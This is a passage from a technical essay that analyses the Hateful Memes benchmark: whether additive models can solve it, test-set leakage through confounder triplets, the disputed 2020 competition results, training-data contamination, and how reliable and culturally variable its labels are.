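An additive model can extend this trick to the whole dataset by giving 1 to every text and every picture in a multimodal hateful meme, 2 to every text that is hateful by itself, and 0 to everything else. The same threshold then classifies all five types of meme correctly, provided that no text or picture needs two different scores. The ceiling for an additive model is therefore close to 100%, compared with 81% for a text-only model on the seen test set. Confounders prevent a model from classifying every meme correctly from one input, as Kiela and colleagues intended, but a model could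 still do so by adding separate scores for the text and the picture.

An additive model might not be able to learn such scores, because it would have to generalise from the training memes to new ones. Late Fusion's 63.2% shows that the encoders of 2020 were not good enough for this. Stronger encoders might be, since a model that has learned which animals, objects and groups often feature in insults, and which phrases often accompany them, has much of the information the additive solution needs.

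Such a model would also flag any harmless meme that combines a suspicious sentence with a suspicious picture. In moderation, that could mean flagging ordinary posts that show members of a frequently attacked group. Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, found that vision-language models had acquired biases that led them to flag benign memes. They also concluded that the image contributes more than the text, whereas Das and colleagues thought that most multimodal baselines favour the text. Neither view establishes whether the models combined the two, because an additive model can rely more on either input.

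### Crossed pairs

A different arrangement of the same kind of material does defeat addition. Take two hateful memes, one with text 1 and image 1 and the other with text 2 and image 2, and suppose that swapping the pictures makes both benign. Write a₁ and a₂ for an additive model's scores for the texts, b₁ and b₂ for its scores for the images, and c for its threshold. To flag both hateful memes, the model needs

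a₁ + b₁ > c and a₂ + b₂ > c

which add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ > 2c. To pass both swapped memes, it needs

a₁ + b₂ ≤ c and a₂ + b₁ ≤ c

which add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ ≤ 2c. The same total cannot be both greater than 2c and at most 2c, so no additive model gets all four right, whatever its scores and threshold.

A model that adds a text score and an image score can classify at most three of the four memes correctly, or 75%. A text-only or image-only model scores exactly 50%, since each text and each picture appears once in a hateful meme and once in a benign one. The proof also works for longer chains. If the pictures in three hateful memes move round by one place to make three benign memes, the total scores of the hateful and benign memes are again equal.

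Swapping the pictures of two hateful memes chosen at random won't reliably make them benign, so each swapped meme needs its own label. The two examples from the original paper roughly illustrate this. "Love the way you smell today" over the tumbleweed is odd but harmless. "Look how many people love you" over the skunk is less clear, since people keep their distance from skunks and someone might take it as a jibe.

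The tumbleweed triplet offers a better route. Its image confounder shows a picture of people, and its text confounder changes "love" to "hate". Kiela and colleagues don't use the fourth combination, "look how many people hate you" over a crowd, which is plainly mean. Adding it produces a crossed design:

| | Tumbleweed | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| "Look how many people love you" | Mean | Benign |
| "Look how many people hate you" | Benign | Mean |

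The skunk triplet has no such fourth meme, because the remark about skunks over a bunch of roses is confusing, not hateful. Whether a triplet can expose an additive model thus depends on a meme that the annotators didn't have to make. They built confounders separately for each hateful meme, and their procedure gave them no reason to look for crossings. A team that wanted crossings could try the fourth combination for every triplet, label the results and keep the hateful ones. Some hateful memes would yield none, as happens with the skunk meme and these captions.

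The missing meme also affects how researchers measure interaction. Miyanishi and Nguyen take a model's score for the hateful meme and subtract its scores for the two confounders. Suppose an additive model gives the hateful meme 0.8, the image confounder 0.4, the text confounder 0.5 and the missing fourth combination 0.1. Their measure gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, although the model has no interaction. Adding the fourth combination's score gives 0, the correct value for any additive model.

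A general test of image-and-text matching already has the crossed layout. In *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built 400 examples, each with two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and the same phrase with the lightbulb and the plants swapped. A model scores how well each caption fits each image, and each example then yields three results:

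- The text score is 1 if the model prefers the right caption for both images.
- The image score is 1 if it prefers the right image for both captions.
- The group score is 1 if it achieves both.

An additive model gets 0 on all three scores. The image's own score cancels out when the model compares two captions, so it needs a₁ > a₂ to choose the right caption for the first image and a₂ > a₁ for the second. The same argument applies to choosing images. Random scoring would get 25% on text, 25% on images and 17% on the group score, so an additive model does worse than guessing. The models that Thrush and colleagues tested in 2022, including CLIP and VisualBERT, rarely beat chance, and only barely when they did.

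Four expert annotators wrote the Winoground examples using pictures from Getty Images, which also supplied the pictures for Hateful Memes. Writing hateful equivalents would be harder, because the captions would have to attack a group in one arrangement and be harmless in the other. The captions would not need identical words, though, since the crossing already ensures that wording alone predicts nothing.

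### Testing a trained model for interaction

Without crossed pairs in the benchmark, researchers can still ask whether a particular model relies on interaction. They usually do this by comparing models, which gives only weak evidence. *Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) multiplied CLIP's image features by its text features so that a classifier could use every combination, and reached an AUROC of 0.858 on Hateful Memes. The result suggests that interactions help, but the score may instead come from something else, such as better features or more careful tuning.

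Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, propose a more direct test, which they call empirical multimodally-additive projection, or EMAP. It keeps the trained model and removes the interaction from its predictions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on every text in the test set with every image, including combinations that don't occur in the data.
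2. Average the scores for each text over all the images, and the scores for each image over all the texts.
3. For each real pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the average over all combinations.
4. Compare the accuracy or AUROC of these new scores with that of the original ones.

Hessel and Lee prove that the new scores are the closest any additive model can come to the original scores, measured by squared error over all the combinations. If performance falls, the model was using interactions to get its answers right. If performance doesn't fall, an additive model would have done as well on that test.

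Two examples show what the test can detect. Suppose a model gives the skunk meme a score of 1 and the other three combinations of those texts and pictures a score of 0. "Love the way you smell today" and the skunk picture each average 0.5, the remark about skunks and the picture of roses each average 0, and the overall average is 0.25. The new score for the skunk meme is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, the two confounders get 0.25 each, and the fourth combination gets −0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, every verdict stays the same. Now suppose a model scores the crossed tumbleweed memes correctly, with 1 for the two mean ones and 0 for the others. Every average is 0.5, so all four new scores are 0.5 and accuracy falls to chance.

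The researchers first checked that the test behaves as it should. On artificial data that require multiplying features of the two inputs, a neural network's score fell from 99.0% to 53.8%. On the balanced VQA dataset of Goyal and colleagues, the vision-language model LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5%, so it relied heavily on interactions. It also got a good deal from the separate inputs, since always giving the most common answer would have scored only 23.4%.

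They then tried seven tasks based on posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, such as predicting a post's sentiment or popularity. Nobody had balanced these datasets to require both inputs. The best interactive model usually beat an additive one, which would normally count as evidence of interaction. But removing the interactions made essentially no difference to performance on six of the seven tasks, and lowered F1 by 2.4 points on the seventh.

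They explain that interactions may matter in the posts and still be too hard for the models to learn from the available data, so the result describes particular models on particular datasets and doesn't settle what the task requires. They also counted how many rules addition can express. With one yes/no feature in the text and one in the image, 14 of the 16 possible rules are additive. The exceptions are "exactly one of the two" and "both or neither", which are the crossed designs. With three features on each side, none of more than 5 million randomly generated rules was perfectly additive. A triplet resembles the one-feature case, but the full range of real memes is probably more like the three-feature case.

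Hessel and Lee mention Hateful Memes as a dataset meant to require both image and text, but they didn't run EMAP on it, and there seems to be no published EMAP result for it. The computation is feasible, since the seen test set needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million model runs. When that is too many, Hessel and Lee suggest repeated random samples of about 500 items, which take 250,000 runs each.

The printed captions are a bigger obstacle, because pairing the skunk meme's text with another meme's image file gives the model a picture that still has the other meme's caption on it. If the model can read text in images, the image's average score includes the effect of combining the picture with its printed words, and EMAP counts this as the picture's separate contribution. The test would then underestimate the interaction. Running it properly would require pictures without captions, with the text supplied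 only as text.

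## Splitting the data and protecting the test set

The ceilings on a text-only classifier hold only if it judges each meme by itself. Entrants in the 2020 competition received the whole test set at once, without labels, and returned a score for every meme. They could therefore compare test memes, and the confounders made such comparisons very informative.

### How a triplet gives its labels away

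The hateful skunk meme shares its picture with the text confounder and its caption with the image confounder, while the two confounders share neither with each other. In any complete triplet, then, the hateful meme is the one that shares an element with both of the others. Zhong searched for triplets linked in this way and set the probability of being hateful to 1 for that meme and 0 for the other two. On the development data, this rule was right about 98% of the time.

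A second rule covers pairs of memes that share a picture or a caption but belong to no triplet. Most such pairs in the training data have one hateful and one benign meme, so Zhong gave 1 to whichever meme his model scored higher and 0 to the other.

Suppose a mediocre model scores the skunk triplet as follows, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Meme | Model's score | Model's verdict | After the triplet rule |
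|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk, "love the way you smell today" | 0.45 | Benign (wrong) | 1: hateful (right) |
| Roses, "love the way you smell today" | 0.55 | Hateful (wrong) | 0: benign (right) |
| Skunk, "skunks have a very particular smell" | 0.20 | Benign (right) | 0: benign (right) |

The triplet rule does not use the model's scores, so it would give the same result even if the model could process neither text nor images. The pair rule's result depends on those scores. If the test set contained only the two skunk memes, the rule would correctly label the one scored 0.45 hateful and the one scored 0.20 benign, although the model alone misses the insult. If it contained only the skunk and roses memes that share a caption, the rule would label the roses meme hateful and get both wrong.

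Zhong estimates that triplets make up about 40% of the development and test sets, and pairs about 10%. If a model is right on 65% of all memes and the triplet rule classifies 40% of them with 98% accuracy, overall accuracy rises to 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.65, or 78%, without any improvement in the model.

He labelled the triplets in both test sets by rule and added them to his training data, which raised accuracy and AUROC by more than 10%. The pair rule added over 3.2% to AUROC when he applied it to each of his 20 models before averaging them, and over 1.5% when he applied it afterwards. He puts the total gain from the rules at more than 13% on both measures, but concedes that they may not be practical in the real world, where platforms don't have a matching harmless version of each hateful post.

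Other entrants used the same links during training, which helped far less than using them to work out the test answers. Lippe and colleagues trained a model to score each hateful meme above the benign meme with the same caption, then tested it on single memes. Its AUROC on the seen test set was 0.781, compared with 0.791 without this training. A contestant on the competition's forum also reported no improvement from training on triplets.

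### Whether the "winning solution" won

Zhong's paper claims to present the challenge's winning solution, which placed first in phase 2 with an AUROC of 0.923 and an accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 84.7% for trained annotators. Under the rules of DrivenData, which hosted the competition, phase 1 standings did not affect prizes and the phase 2 ranking was subject to verification.

The paper is dated 3 December 2020. Eight days later, Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020) listed five winning entries, the best with an AUROC of 0.8450. Zhong was not among the winners. He had probably led the provisional ranking, but the announcement gives no reason for his absence from the final one.

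Contestants had already argued on the forum about exploiting the confounders. In *Phase 2 Submissions Cheating?*, VictorCallejas pointed to scores near 0.90, when people reached about 0.82 and Facebook AI's best baseline 0.71. He suspected several practices, including searching for repeated pictures and captions. Others replied that no rule forbade it. In a thread that Greg started, a member of a leading team wrote that he had trained around 2,000 models without reaching superhuman scores, and that repeated texts and images could raise scores "dramatically". After ipr999 and others had argued that a model should have no information about its test data, the organisers announced that they had reviewed the top scores and updated the leaderboard. They did not say which entries had moved or why.

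The rules were clearer about training on test memes, but only late in the competition. In *Pseudo labeling*, ngcferreira asked whether contestants could add their model's predictions on the test set to its training data, and the organisers answered that this broke the dataset licence. One contestant replied that his team had been doing it for a month. Zhong's use of the triplet rule falls under this ruling, since he trained on test memes he had labelled himself. His pair rule only adjusted predictions, which contestants thought the rules allowed.

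### What the unseen test set protected

The unseen test set consisted of new memes, so nobody could have tuned a model to it during phase 1. Contestants also had fewer attempts in phase 2. Lippe and colleagues could submit once a day in phase 1 and three times in total in phase 2.

Limiting attempts matters because the best of many scores is partly luck. A model with 65% accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points on the 1,000 memes in the seen test set and 1.1 points on the 2,000 in the unseen set. If a team submits 100 equally good models with independent errors to the seen set, the best score will on average be about 3.8 points above the models' true accuracy. With three attempts on the unseen set, the gap is about 0.9 points. Real submissions from one team resemble each other, so both gaps are smaller in practice, but the gap is still larger on the seen set.

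The triplet leak came from information in the memes themselves, not in the leaderboard, so neither new memes nor fewer attempts could stop it. The new set may even have made it worse, because it contained no unimodal hate or random benign memes, so every meme in it belonged to the confounder scheme.

### Confounders chosen against one model

The unseen set also contained what Lippe and colleagues call dynamic adversarial benign confounders, which Facebook AI selected because VisualBERT misclassified them. Lippe and colleagues counted 674 of these among the set's 2,000 memes, more than half of its confounders.

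This kind of selection removes easy items, but it puts the model used for selection at a disadvantage. If Facebook AI selected items using VisualBERT's predictions, that copy of VisualBERT gets all 674 selected items wrong. Its accuracy then cannot exceed 1,326 out of 2,000, or 66.3%, a limit that doesn't apply to other models.

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each classify 70% of ordinary confounders correctly and make unrelated errors. The test has 597 ordinary confounders and 674 chosen because A got them wrong. A is right on about 418 of the 1,271, or 33%, and B on about 890, or 70%. If the designers had chosen confounders that B got wrong, the ranking would be reversed. Real models make many of the same mistakes, particularly if they learned from the same captioned photographs, so the gap would be smaller. But part of a new model's lead over the model used for selection is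 still an artefact, and models similar to the one used for selection also score lower than they otherwise would.

Results from the competition suggest that the handicap was mostly specific to one trained copy of VisualBERT. Velioglu and Rose (2020), in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, came third using only VisualBERT, starting from a version pretrained on different captions and taking a majority vote of 27 models. Lippe and colleagues' three UNITER ensembles did slightly better on the unseen test set, with AUROCs of 0.803 to 0.805, than on the seen one, where all three scored 0.791. The two sets differ in other ways too, but memes that were hard for VisualBERT evidently did not make the test harder for UNITER.

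Selecting items that a model gets wrong also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the candidate confounders are actually hateful, and the model calls 70% of these hateful but only 30% of the truly benign ones. Of the confounders the model calls hateful, 11% then have the wrong label, more than double the original share. A second rating of the selected confounders would have been worthwhile. Designers can also select against several dissimilar models, and mark the selected items so that researchers can report scores with and without them. The released Hateful Memes files do not mark these items.

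### Training on one kind of hate and testing on another

Most hateful memes in the training set are hateful in the picture or the words alone, but this is not true of the test sets. A classifier that flagged exactly this kind of meme would get 7,400 of the 8,500 training memes right, or 87%, against about 62% on either test set. A model that ignored the combination of picture and words would therefore lose only 13 points of training accuracy.

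Prize-winners tried several corrections. Lippe and colleagues made image confounders like the roses three times as likely to appear in a training batch. They also multiplied the penalty for errors on hateful memes by 1.8, which gave the hateful 36% of training memes about as much total weight as the benign 64%. Their own comparison gives little support to their claim that the oversampling was effective. On the development set, an ensemble of ten models had an AUROC of 0.798 without oversampling, 0.796 with it, and 0.800 with both changes. Averaging many models probably helped more than either change, since a single UNITER scored 0.780.

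They also tried to make the model rely less on captions by randomly switching off more of the connections between words than of those between words and picture, but this did not help.

The development data were also useful for training because their mixture resembled the test set's. For their final entry, Lippe and colleagues added half of the seen development set to the training data in each round and used the other half for validation, keeping memes with the same caption in the same half. This entry scored 0.8053 on the unseen test set, compared with 0.8033 and 0.8040 for their two entries that did not train on development data. They credit the extra multimodal examples for the gain, but a difference of 0.001 to 0.002 on 2,000 memes could easily be due to chance.

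Velioglu and Rose added to their training data only the 100 seen development memes that do not recur in the unseen development set, which kept that set clean for validation. By Lippe and colleagues' counts, those 100 must be the unimodal hateful and random benign memes, so the model could learn nothing from them about combining picture and words. Velioglu and Rose also added 328 memes from *Memotion*, a set of 14,000 annotated memes, after relabelling them by hand because they judged most of the original labels wrong.

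### Rules for splitting and scoring

A benchmark with confounders should keep related memes in the same set. Designers can link any two memes that share a picture or a caption, then assign each connected group as a whole to training, development or test. They should record the links while making the confounders, because recovering them later is unreliable. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) used CLIP features to search for copies of images. At the similarity threshold they chose for near-identical images, they found every unaltered copy but only 16% of copies that had been cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise changed.

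Ramos and colleagues also found that leaked images usually inflate scores but can lower them when the training and test labels differ. With confounders the labels nearly always differ. A model that has memorised the skunk photograph from a benign training meme may label the hateful test meme benign, while a contestant who knows how the benchmark works will infer from the same photograph that the test meme is hateful.

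Grouping prevents leaks between the training and test sets, but it leaves whole triplets in the test file, where contestants can compare them. Scoring each meme separately would fix this. One contestant in the forum dispute proposed a third phase with no repeated pictures or captions, and a rule, taken from speaker-recognition contests, that every decision must be independent of the other test items. Removing the repeats would defeat the purpose of the confounders. The independence rule keeps them, but organisers can enforce it only by running the entries themselves, giving each program one meme at a time and clearing its memory after each. For a general assistant, the equivalent is a new conversation for every meme, since putting several test memes in one prompt would let it compare them.

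The third rule is to withhold the test labels permanently, which is no longer possible for Hateful Memes. In *Can i submit now?*, a thread started by mohri, the organisers said that the research team planned to release the test sets with their labels. A public copy from Facebook AI lists both the seen and unseen test files. Publication let researchers analyse errors after the contest closed, but later models may have been trained on the test data.

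### Leaks into the training data of newer models

According to Ramos and colleagues, when OpenAI checked CLIP's training data for copies of its test sets, Hateful Memes was among the few without substantial overlap, because Facebook AI created it after OpenAI had collected the data. Newer models do not have that protection. Hugging Face's *the_cauldron*, a collection of images and text for training vision-language models, includes a Hateful Memes subset of 8,500 rows, the same size as the benchmark's training set. That subset was then included in the training data of LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, and appears in the list of training files in *Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale* (2026).

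Training on these collections is legitimate, but the resulting model has already been trained on the task, even if a paper describes it as untuned. Half of the confounders for the seen test set are probably in the training set, so the training data probably includes many test photographs and captions with the opposite label.

No published study seems to have shown that a particular model was trained on the test memes, and the leading companies do not disclose enough for outsiders to check. Evidence from other benchmarks makes such overlap a reasonable worry. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) found in *FineVision* that 2.15% to 3.05% of the images in three open training collections, including the Cauldron, also appear in common benchmarks. When they removed those images and retrained, average scores on 11 benchmarks fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points.

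Researchers still use the public files. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests GPT-4o and other models on both test sets, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses 500 memes from the seen development set. The models' scores may reflect both memory of these files and judgement, in unknown proportions.

Changing the test items can help separate the two. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), researchers deliberately trained models on benchmark questions and then tested them on altered versions. Models that had not trained on the questions did about as well on the altered items, while the scores of those that had fell by as much as 45.58%. A team could do the same for Hateful Memes by making new confounders for old memes and keeping them private.

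Comparing scores on old and new benchmarks is a rougher check for contamination. Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) report in *FBHM* that models with high accuracy on standard meme datasets perform almost at random on 5,000 newly constructed memes. They attribute the drop to shortcuts that work only on the older datasets. Memorised test items or a harder benchmark would produce the same pattern, so the drop alone cannot establish contamination.

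## Labelling: definitions, disagreement and corrected labels

A model's answer counts as correct when it matches the label, so a benchmark's scores can be no more reliable than its labels. Trained annotators labelled Hateful Memes using a detailed definition, but Facebook AI still had to correct many of the labels during the competition.

### Agreement among the annotators

Kiela and colleagues first reported a Cohen's kappa of 67.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, and later 68.4. If between a third and two thirds of the rated memes were hateful, and the ratings had been a plain yes or no, a kappa of 68.4 would mean that two annotators agreed on 84% to 86% of the memes and disagreed on roughly one in seven, despite having had the same training in the same definition.

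Some of the disagreement probably comes from the rules rather than the memes. Kiela and colleagues point to the definition's exceptions, such as the one for attacks on terrorist organisations. An annotator can fully understand a meme and still misapply the exception. Majority votes and expert reviews settled disputes, which should have made the final labels more reliable than a single annotator's ratings.

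### What the human score of 84.7% means

Kiela and colleagues measured human accuracy by having a different group of annotators label the test set. These annotators matched the labels 84.7% of the time. Separate annotators handled ten batches, and accuracy on every batch was between 83% and 87%.

That range is surprisingly narrow if each batch held 100 memes, because chance alone would give each score a standard error of 3.6 points, and ten scores would typically spread over about 11 points. With 1,000 memes per batch, the expected spread is about 3.5 points, close to the observed one. Kiela and colleagues do not give the batch size, but each annotator probably labelled much more than a tenth of the test set.

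The figure is a good estimate of how often one trained person agrees with the labels, but higher accuracy is possible. If three such people voted and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right 94% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because their errors are surely related. A model can also learn from 8,500 labelled memes how these annotators treated borderline cases, which a newcomer with four hours of training cannot do.

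Some competition entrants beat the human accuracy of 84.7%. VentureBeat's *AI still struggles to recognize hateful memes, but it's slowly improving* reported top-three accuracies of 83.4%, 85.6% and 85.8% on the public leaderboard. Zhong reached 86.8%, largely by working out labels from repeated pictures and captions. Beating the human score therefore doesn't prove that a model understands memes as well as people do.

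The human score also applies to only one mixture of memes. Facebook AI planned for a fifth of the seen test set to be unimodal hate or random benign memes, which should be easier to classify than the rest. The unseen test set has neither, so people might well do worse on it.

### The corrected labels

Facebook AI had the whole dataset annotated again because of errors found during the competition. Zhong writes that the two phases shared the same training memes but that about 10% of the labels, or about 850 of the 8,500, changed for phase 2.

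Kiela and colleagues then published new baselines. This explains why some papers give Text BERT 59.2% and others 62.8%.

| Model, seen test set | Accuracy, first labels | Accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Text BERT | 59.2% | 62.8% |
| VisualBERT COCO | 64.7% | 69.5% |

Cleaner labels may explain the whole rise. If 10% of the first test labels were wrong at random, a model that is right on 69.5% of the corrected labels would have scored 0.9 × 69.5 + 0.1 × 30.5 = 65.6% on the first ones, and Text BERT would have scored 60.2%. Both predictions are within a point of the measured scores, and noisier training data could account for the remaining difference. Comparing a new model's score on the corrected labels with VisualBERT's score on the first labels therefore overstates the new model's improvement by almost five points.

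The human score should be corrected in the same way, but apparently has not been. The paper gives it as 84.7% both before and after the re-annotation, so it was probably measured against the first labels. On the same assumption of 10% random errors, the annotators' accuracy on the corrected labels would be about 93%. But people tend to misjudge the same memes, and if the second group repeated the first group's mistakes, its accuracy on the corrected labels could be as low as 75%. The well-known gap between 64.7% for the best model and 84.7% for people was therefore probably measured on labels that Facebook AI has since replaced.

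The second annotation was presumably also the first independent check on whether the confounders were benign.

### Relabelling by group and type of attack

A hateful label does not specify whom a meme attacks or how. *Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task on Fine Grained Hateful Memes* (Mathias, Nie and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition at the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH) for which professional moderators added this information to the hateful memes. Three moderators examined each meme and could choose one or more of five protected groups and seven types of attack, or answer "not sure". The majority decided the final labels.

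Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that allows for several annotators and several labels per item, was 0.77 for the targeted group and 0.66 for the type of attack. Mathias and colleagues treat 0.66 as the lowest usable value. The difference makes sense because a meme's target is usually clear, while the attack types "contempt", "inferiority" and "mocking" overlap.

| Protected group | Training memes | Type of attack | Training memes |
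|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1,078 | Dehumanising | 1,318 |
| Race | 1,008 | Inferiority | 658 |
| Sex | 746 | Inciting violence | 407 |
| Nationality | 325 | Mocking | 378 |
| Disability | 255 | Contempt | 235 |
| | | Slurs | 205 |
| | | Exclusion | 114 |

Annotators removed open calls to violence before rebuilding the memes, but 14% of the hateful training memes still incite violence. The moderators' definition includes implicit calls, which the annotators evidently did not remove. Some categories are too small for reliable scores. For example, the seen test set has only 12 memes that call for exclusion and 10 that contain slurs.

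The proportions in each category also depend on the labelling scheme. When Kiela and colleagues sorted the hateful memes in the development set, 30% compared people to animals, objects or criminals, and 47% attacked race or ethnicity. The moderators classed 49% of the hateful memes in that set as dehumanising and 32% as attacks on race. The share attacking religion was 39% both times. The earlier scheme allowed only one type of attack per meme, and corrections to the labels may also have contributed to the differences.

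Scores from this competition look high: the VisualBERT baseline had an AUROC of 0.864 for the group attacked and 0.873 for the type of attack, against 0.754 on the ordinary hateful-or-not task. But a program that answered "none" for every meme scored 0.70 and 0.72, whereas a constant answer on the ordinary task scores 0.50. The published counts reproduce the 0.70 and 0.72 if the scorer pools all possible answers across all memes. "None" is right for 520 of the 1,000 test memes and each other answer is rarely right, so always answering "none" ranks many correct answers above wrong ones.

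A BERT model given only the captions scored 0.876 and 0.881, slightly above VisualBERT on both tasks. Mathias and colleagues suspect that it may have learned unintended biases in the data. The task may also favour text, because a caption that mentions a religion narrows down the possible targets even when only the picture shows whether the meme is an attack.

### Separating tone from content

The skunk meme is rude to one person and attacks no group. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) has labels that fit such memes. It labels 2,030 memes from Hateful Memes, about 21% of the dataset, for incivility and intolerance. Incivility is a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone. Intolerance is content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, segregation, violent speech, or stereotypes that disqualify a group.

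Two experts and a trained non-expert labelled every meme. After a session to align their interpretations, they went back over the memes on which the experts had disagreed, and a majority of the three decided the label. The experts agreed with each other on 88% of memes for incivility and 90% for intolerance, with kappas of 0.77 and 0.78. Their kappas with the non-expert were only 0.37 to 0.42. Because two experts who agree outvote the non-expert, the non-expert could affect the label of only about one meme in ten, so the labels mostly reflect the two experts' reading of the scheme.

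| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

The skunk meme would be uncivil but tolerant, like 13% of the sample. The 6% that are civil but intolerant are a greater worry for moderators, because they attack a group politely and a system that detects rude language may miss them.

Herrmann and colleagues then compared their labels with the original ones. "Hateful" matched "intolerant" on 89% of the memes and "uncivil" on 80%, so the annotators of Hateful Memes seem to have judged content more than tone. Of the memes with racist content, 92% were labelled "hateful", and the figures for religious and gender intolerance were similar. But only 35% of the 63 memes that delegitimise political opponents or call for their elimination were labelled "hateful", the same share as in the whole sample. This follows from the definition, which does not list political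 views as a protected characteristic. Herrmann and colleagues object that the exclusion is implicit, so people who use the benchmark may not notice it.

They also report that two open vision-language models, each with 7 billion parameters, missed a smaller share of the memes they were trained to flag when trained on the new labels. LLaVA-1.6 missed 75% of hateful memes after training on the original labels, but 52% of intolerant memes after training on the new ones. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share fell from 58% to 36%. False alarms rose to 9% for both models, from 1% for LLaVA-1.6 and 4% for Qwen2.5-VL.

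These results are less certain than the comparison of labels because the test had 407 memes and the training was unstable. Over five runs on the original labels, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the validation set averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A model that flags almost nothing might also improve if its developers lowered the threshold for flagging.

### The same memes in five countries

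All these relabelling projects assume that careful annotators would agree on one label. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) tested this assumption across countries in *Multi3Hate*. They collected English memes from a website where users caption shared picture templates, and translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Two native speakers checked each translation. The final set has 300 memes, each in five languages. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled every meme in their own language, using the United Nations' definition of hate speech. Each country's label was the majority vote of its annotators.

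On average, two countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often, on 78%, and the United States and India least often, on 67%. All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes. American annotators called 51% of the memes hateful and Chinese annotators 63%.

One of the memes alludes to New Year's Eve in Cologne, and only the German annotators considered it hateful. The city recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints over the events of that night in 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a dispute over refugee policy followed. The caption looks harmless to someone who doesn't know this history, so the disagreement comes partly from a difference in knowledge.

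Not all the disagreement is cultural. Bui and colleagues also drew pairs of random groups of five annotators from all the countries together, 30,000 times, and these groups agreed on 79% of the memes on average. Nationality adds about 5 percentage points of disagreement on average, and 12 between the United States and India. Seven of the ten pairs of countries agreed significantly less often than the random groups.

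Bui and colleagues asked seven bilingual people with ties to both the US and India to explain why Americans and Indians had labelled memes differently. Of the reasons they gave, 84.6% concerned culture, such as social norms, sensitivity about minorities, or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Another 10.3% concerned ambiguous memes and 5.2% translation errors. These people knew that the two countries had disagreed, which may have encouraged cultural answers.

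Agreement was lowest on memes about transgender people, at 61% on average and 42% between the United States and China. Those memes use 3 of the 45 templates, so the figures are probably based on about 20 memes.

Because of these differences, a model that reproduced the American labels perfectly would score 67% against the Indian ones. Bui and colleagues found that the models of 2024 agreed more with American judgements. GPT-4o, for example, matched 75.8% of the American labels and 63.1% of the Indian ones on the English memes. Prompts in the local language made little difference, and naming the country in the prompt generally lowered accuracy. The memes in Hateful Memes come from American Facebook groups, so a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence of how well a model would moderate memes in other countries.

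### The dispute over a binary label

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Kiela and colleagues argued that detecting hate speech is not strictly a yes-or-no problem, since people disagree about the same meme, and asked whether the opposite of hateful speech must be harmless. Kiela and colleagues defended the binary label because it makes models easy to score and matches the decision platforms have to make, which is to remove hateful memes but leave up those that are merely disagreeable. They accepted that finer labels can be valuable but considered them beyond the paper's scope.

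The argument about scoring is sound for a competition that needs one ranking. The argument about action holds only if removal is the platform's only option. Moderators can also add a warning or show a post to fewer people, and those choices depend on how severe a meme is and whom it attacks. Herrmann and colleagues add that platforms may reasonably differ over whether to moderate political intolerance or rudeness. Finer labels let each platform set its own yes-or-no rule, and they cannot be recovered from binary labels.

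Finer labels still leave boundary cases. The moderators' alpha of 0.66 for types of attack and the non-expert's low kappas suggest that more categories give annotators more to disagree about. Publishing the individual ratings would be an easy improvement, because the released files contain only the final label, so a meme that everyone found hateful looks the same as one that split the annotators two to one.

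### When one change leaves the label in doubt

Binary labels are especially awkward for confounders, because the design requires changing one element to turn a hateful meme into a benign one, and a small change may leave the meme somewhere in between. Suppose an annotator replaces the skunk with a bar of soap and keeps "love the way you smell today". Some people will read this as a compliment on a fresh scent and others as a hint that the reader needed a wash. The roses are clearer because they have no connection with being dirty.

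Captions raise the same difficulty. Changing "love" to "notice" in the skunk meme's caption alters only one word but leaves the insult intact. "Skunks have a very particular smell" removes the insult, but it is an almost entirely new sentence. Smaller changes better isolate what makes a meme hateful, but they are more likely to leave some of the hate in place.

When a confounder is made from real hate, the element it keeps can still carry its hateful associations. Kiela and colleagues found that the name of a household appliance used to demean women was among the ten most frequent words in both multimodal hate and image confounders. The caption is innocent over a photograph of the appliance, but an annotator who knows the joke may still read it as demeaning, particularly after working on the hateful version. Someone who has not seen that version may find nothing wrong.

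The released labels show little trace of such doubts. Zhong's rule that a triplet has one hateful and two benign memes was right about 98% of the time on the development data. The confounders may be clearly benign, or annotators may have labelled them benign because they expected them to be. Designers could distinguish these explanations by having raters who have never seen the hateful original label the confounders, with a "not sure" option, and keeping only those that most raters call definitely benign.

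Label errors affect scores more when examples are scored in groups than when they are scored singly. If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, only 81% of pairs and 73% of triplets have entirely correct labels, so a model with perfect judgement would be marked right on every member of a triplet only 73% of the time.

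## Found memes and rebuilt memes compared

Facebook AI's annotators made every meme in Hateful Memes with one tool and one company's photographs. Kirk and colleagues tested whether models trained on this set also work on memes as people post them.

### Memes from Pinterest

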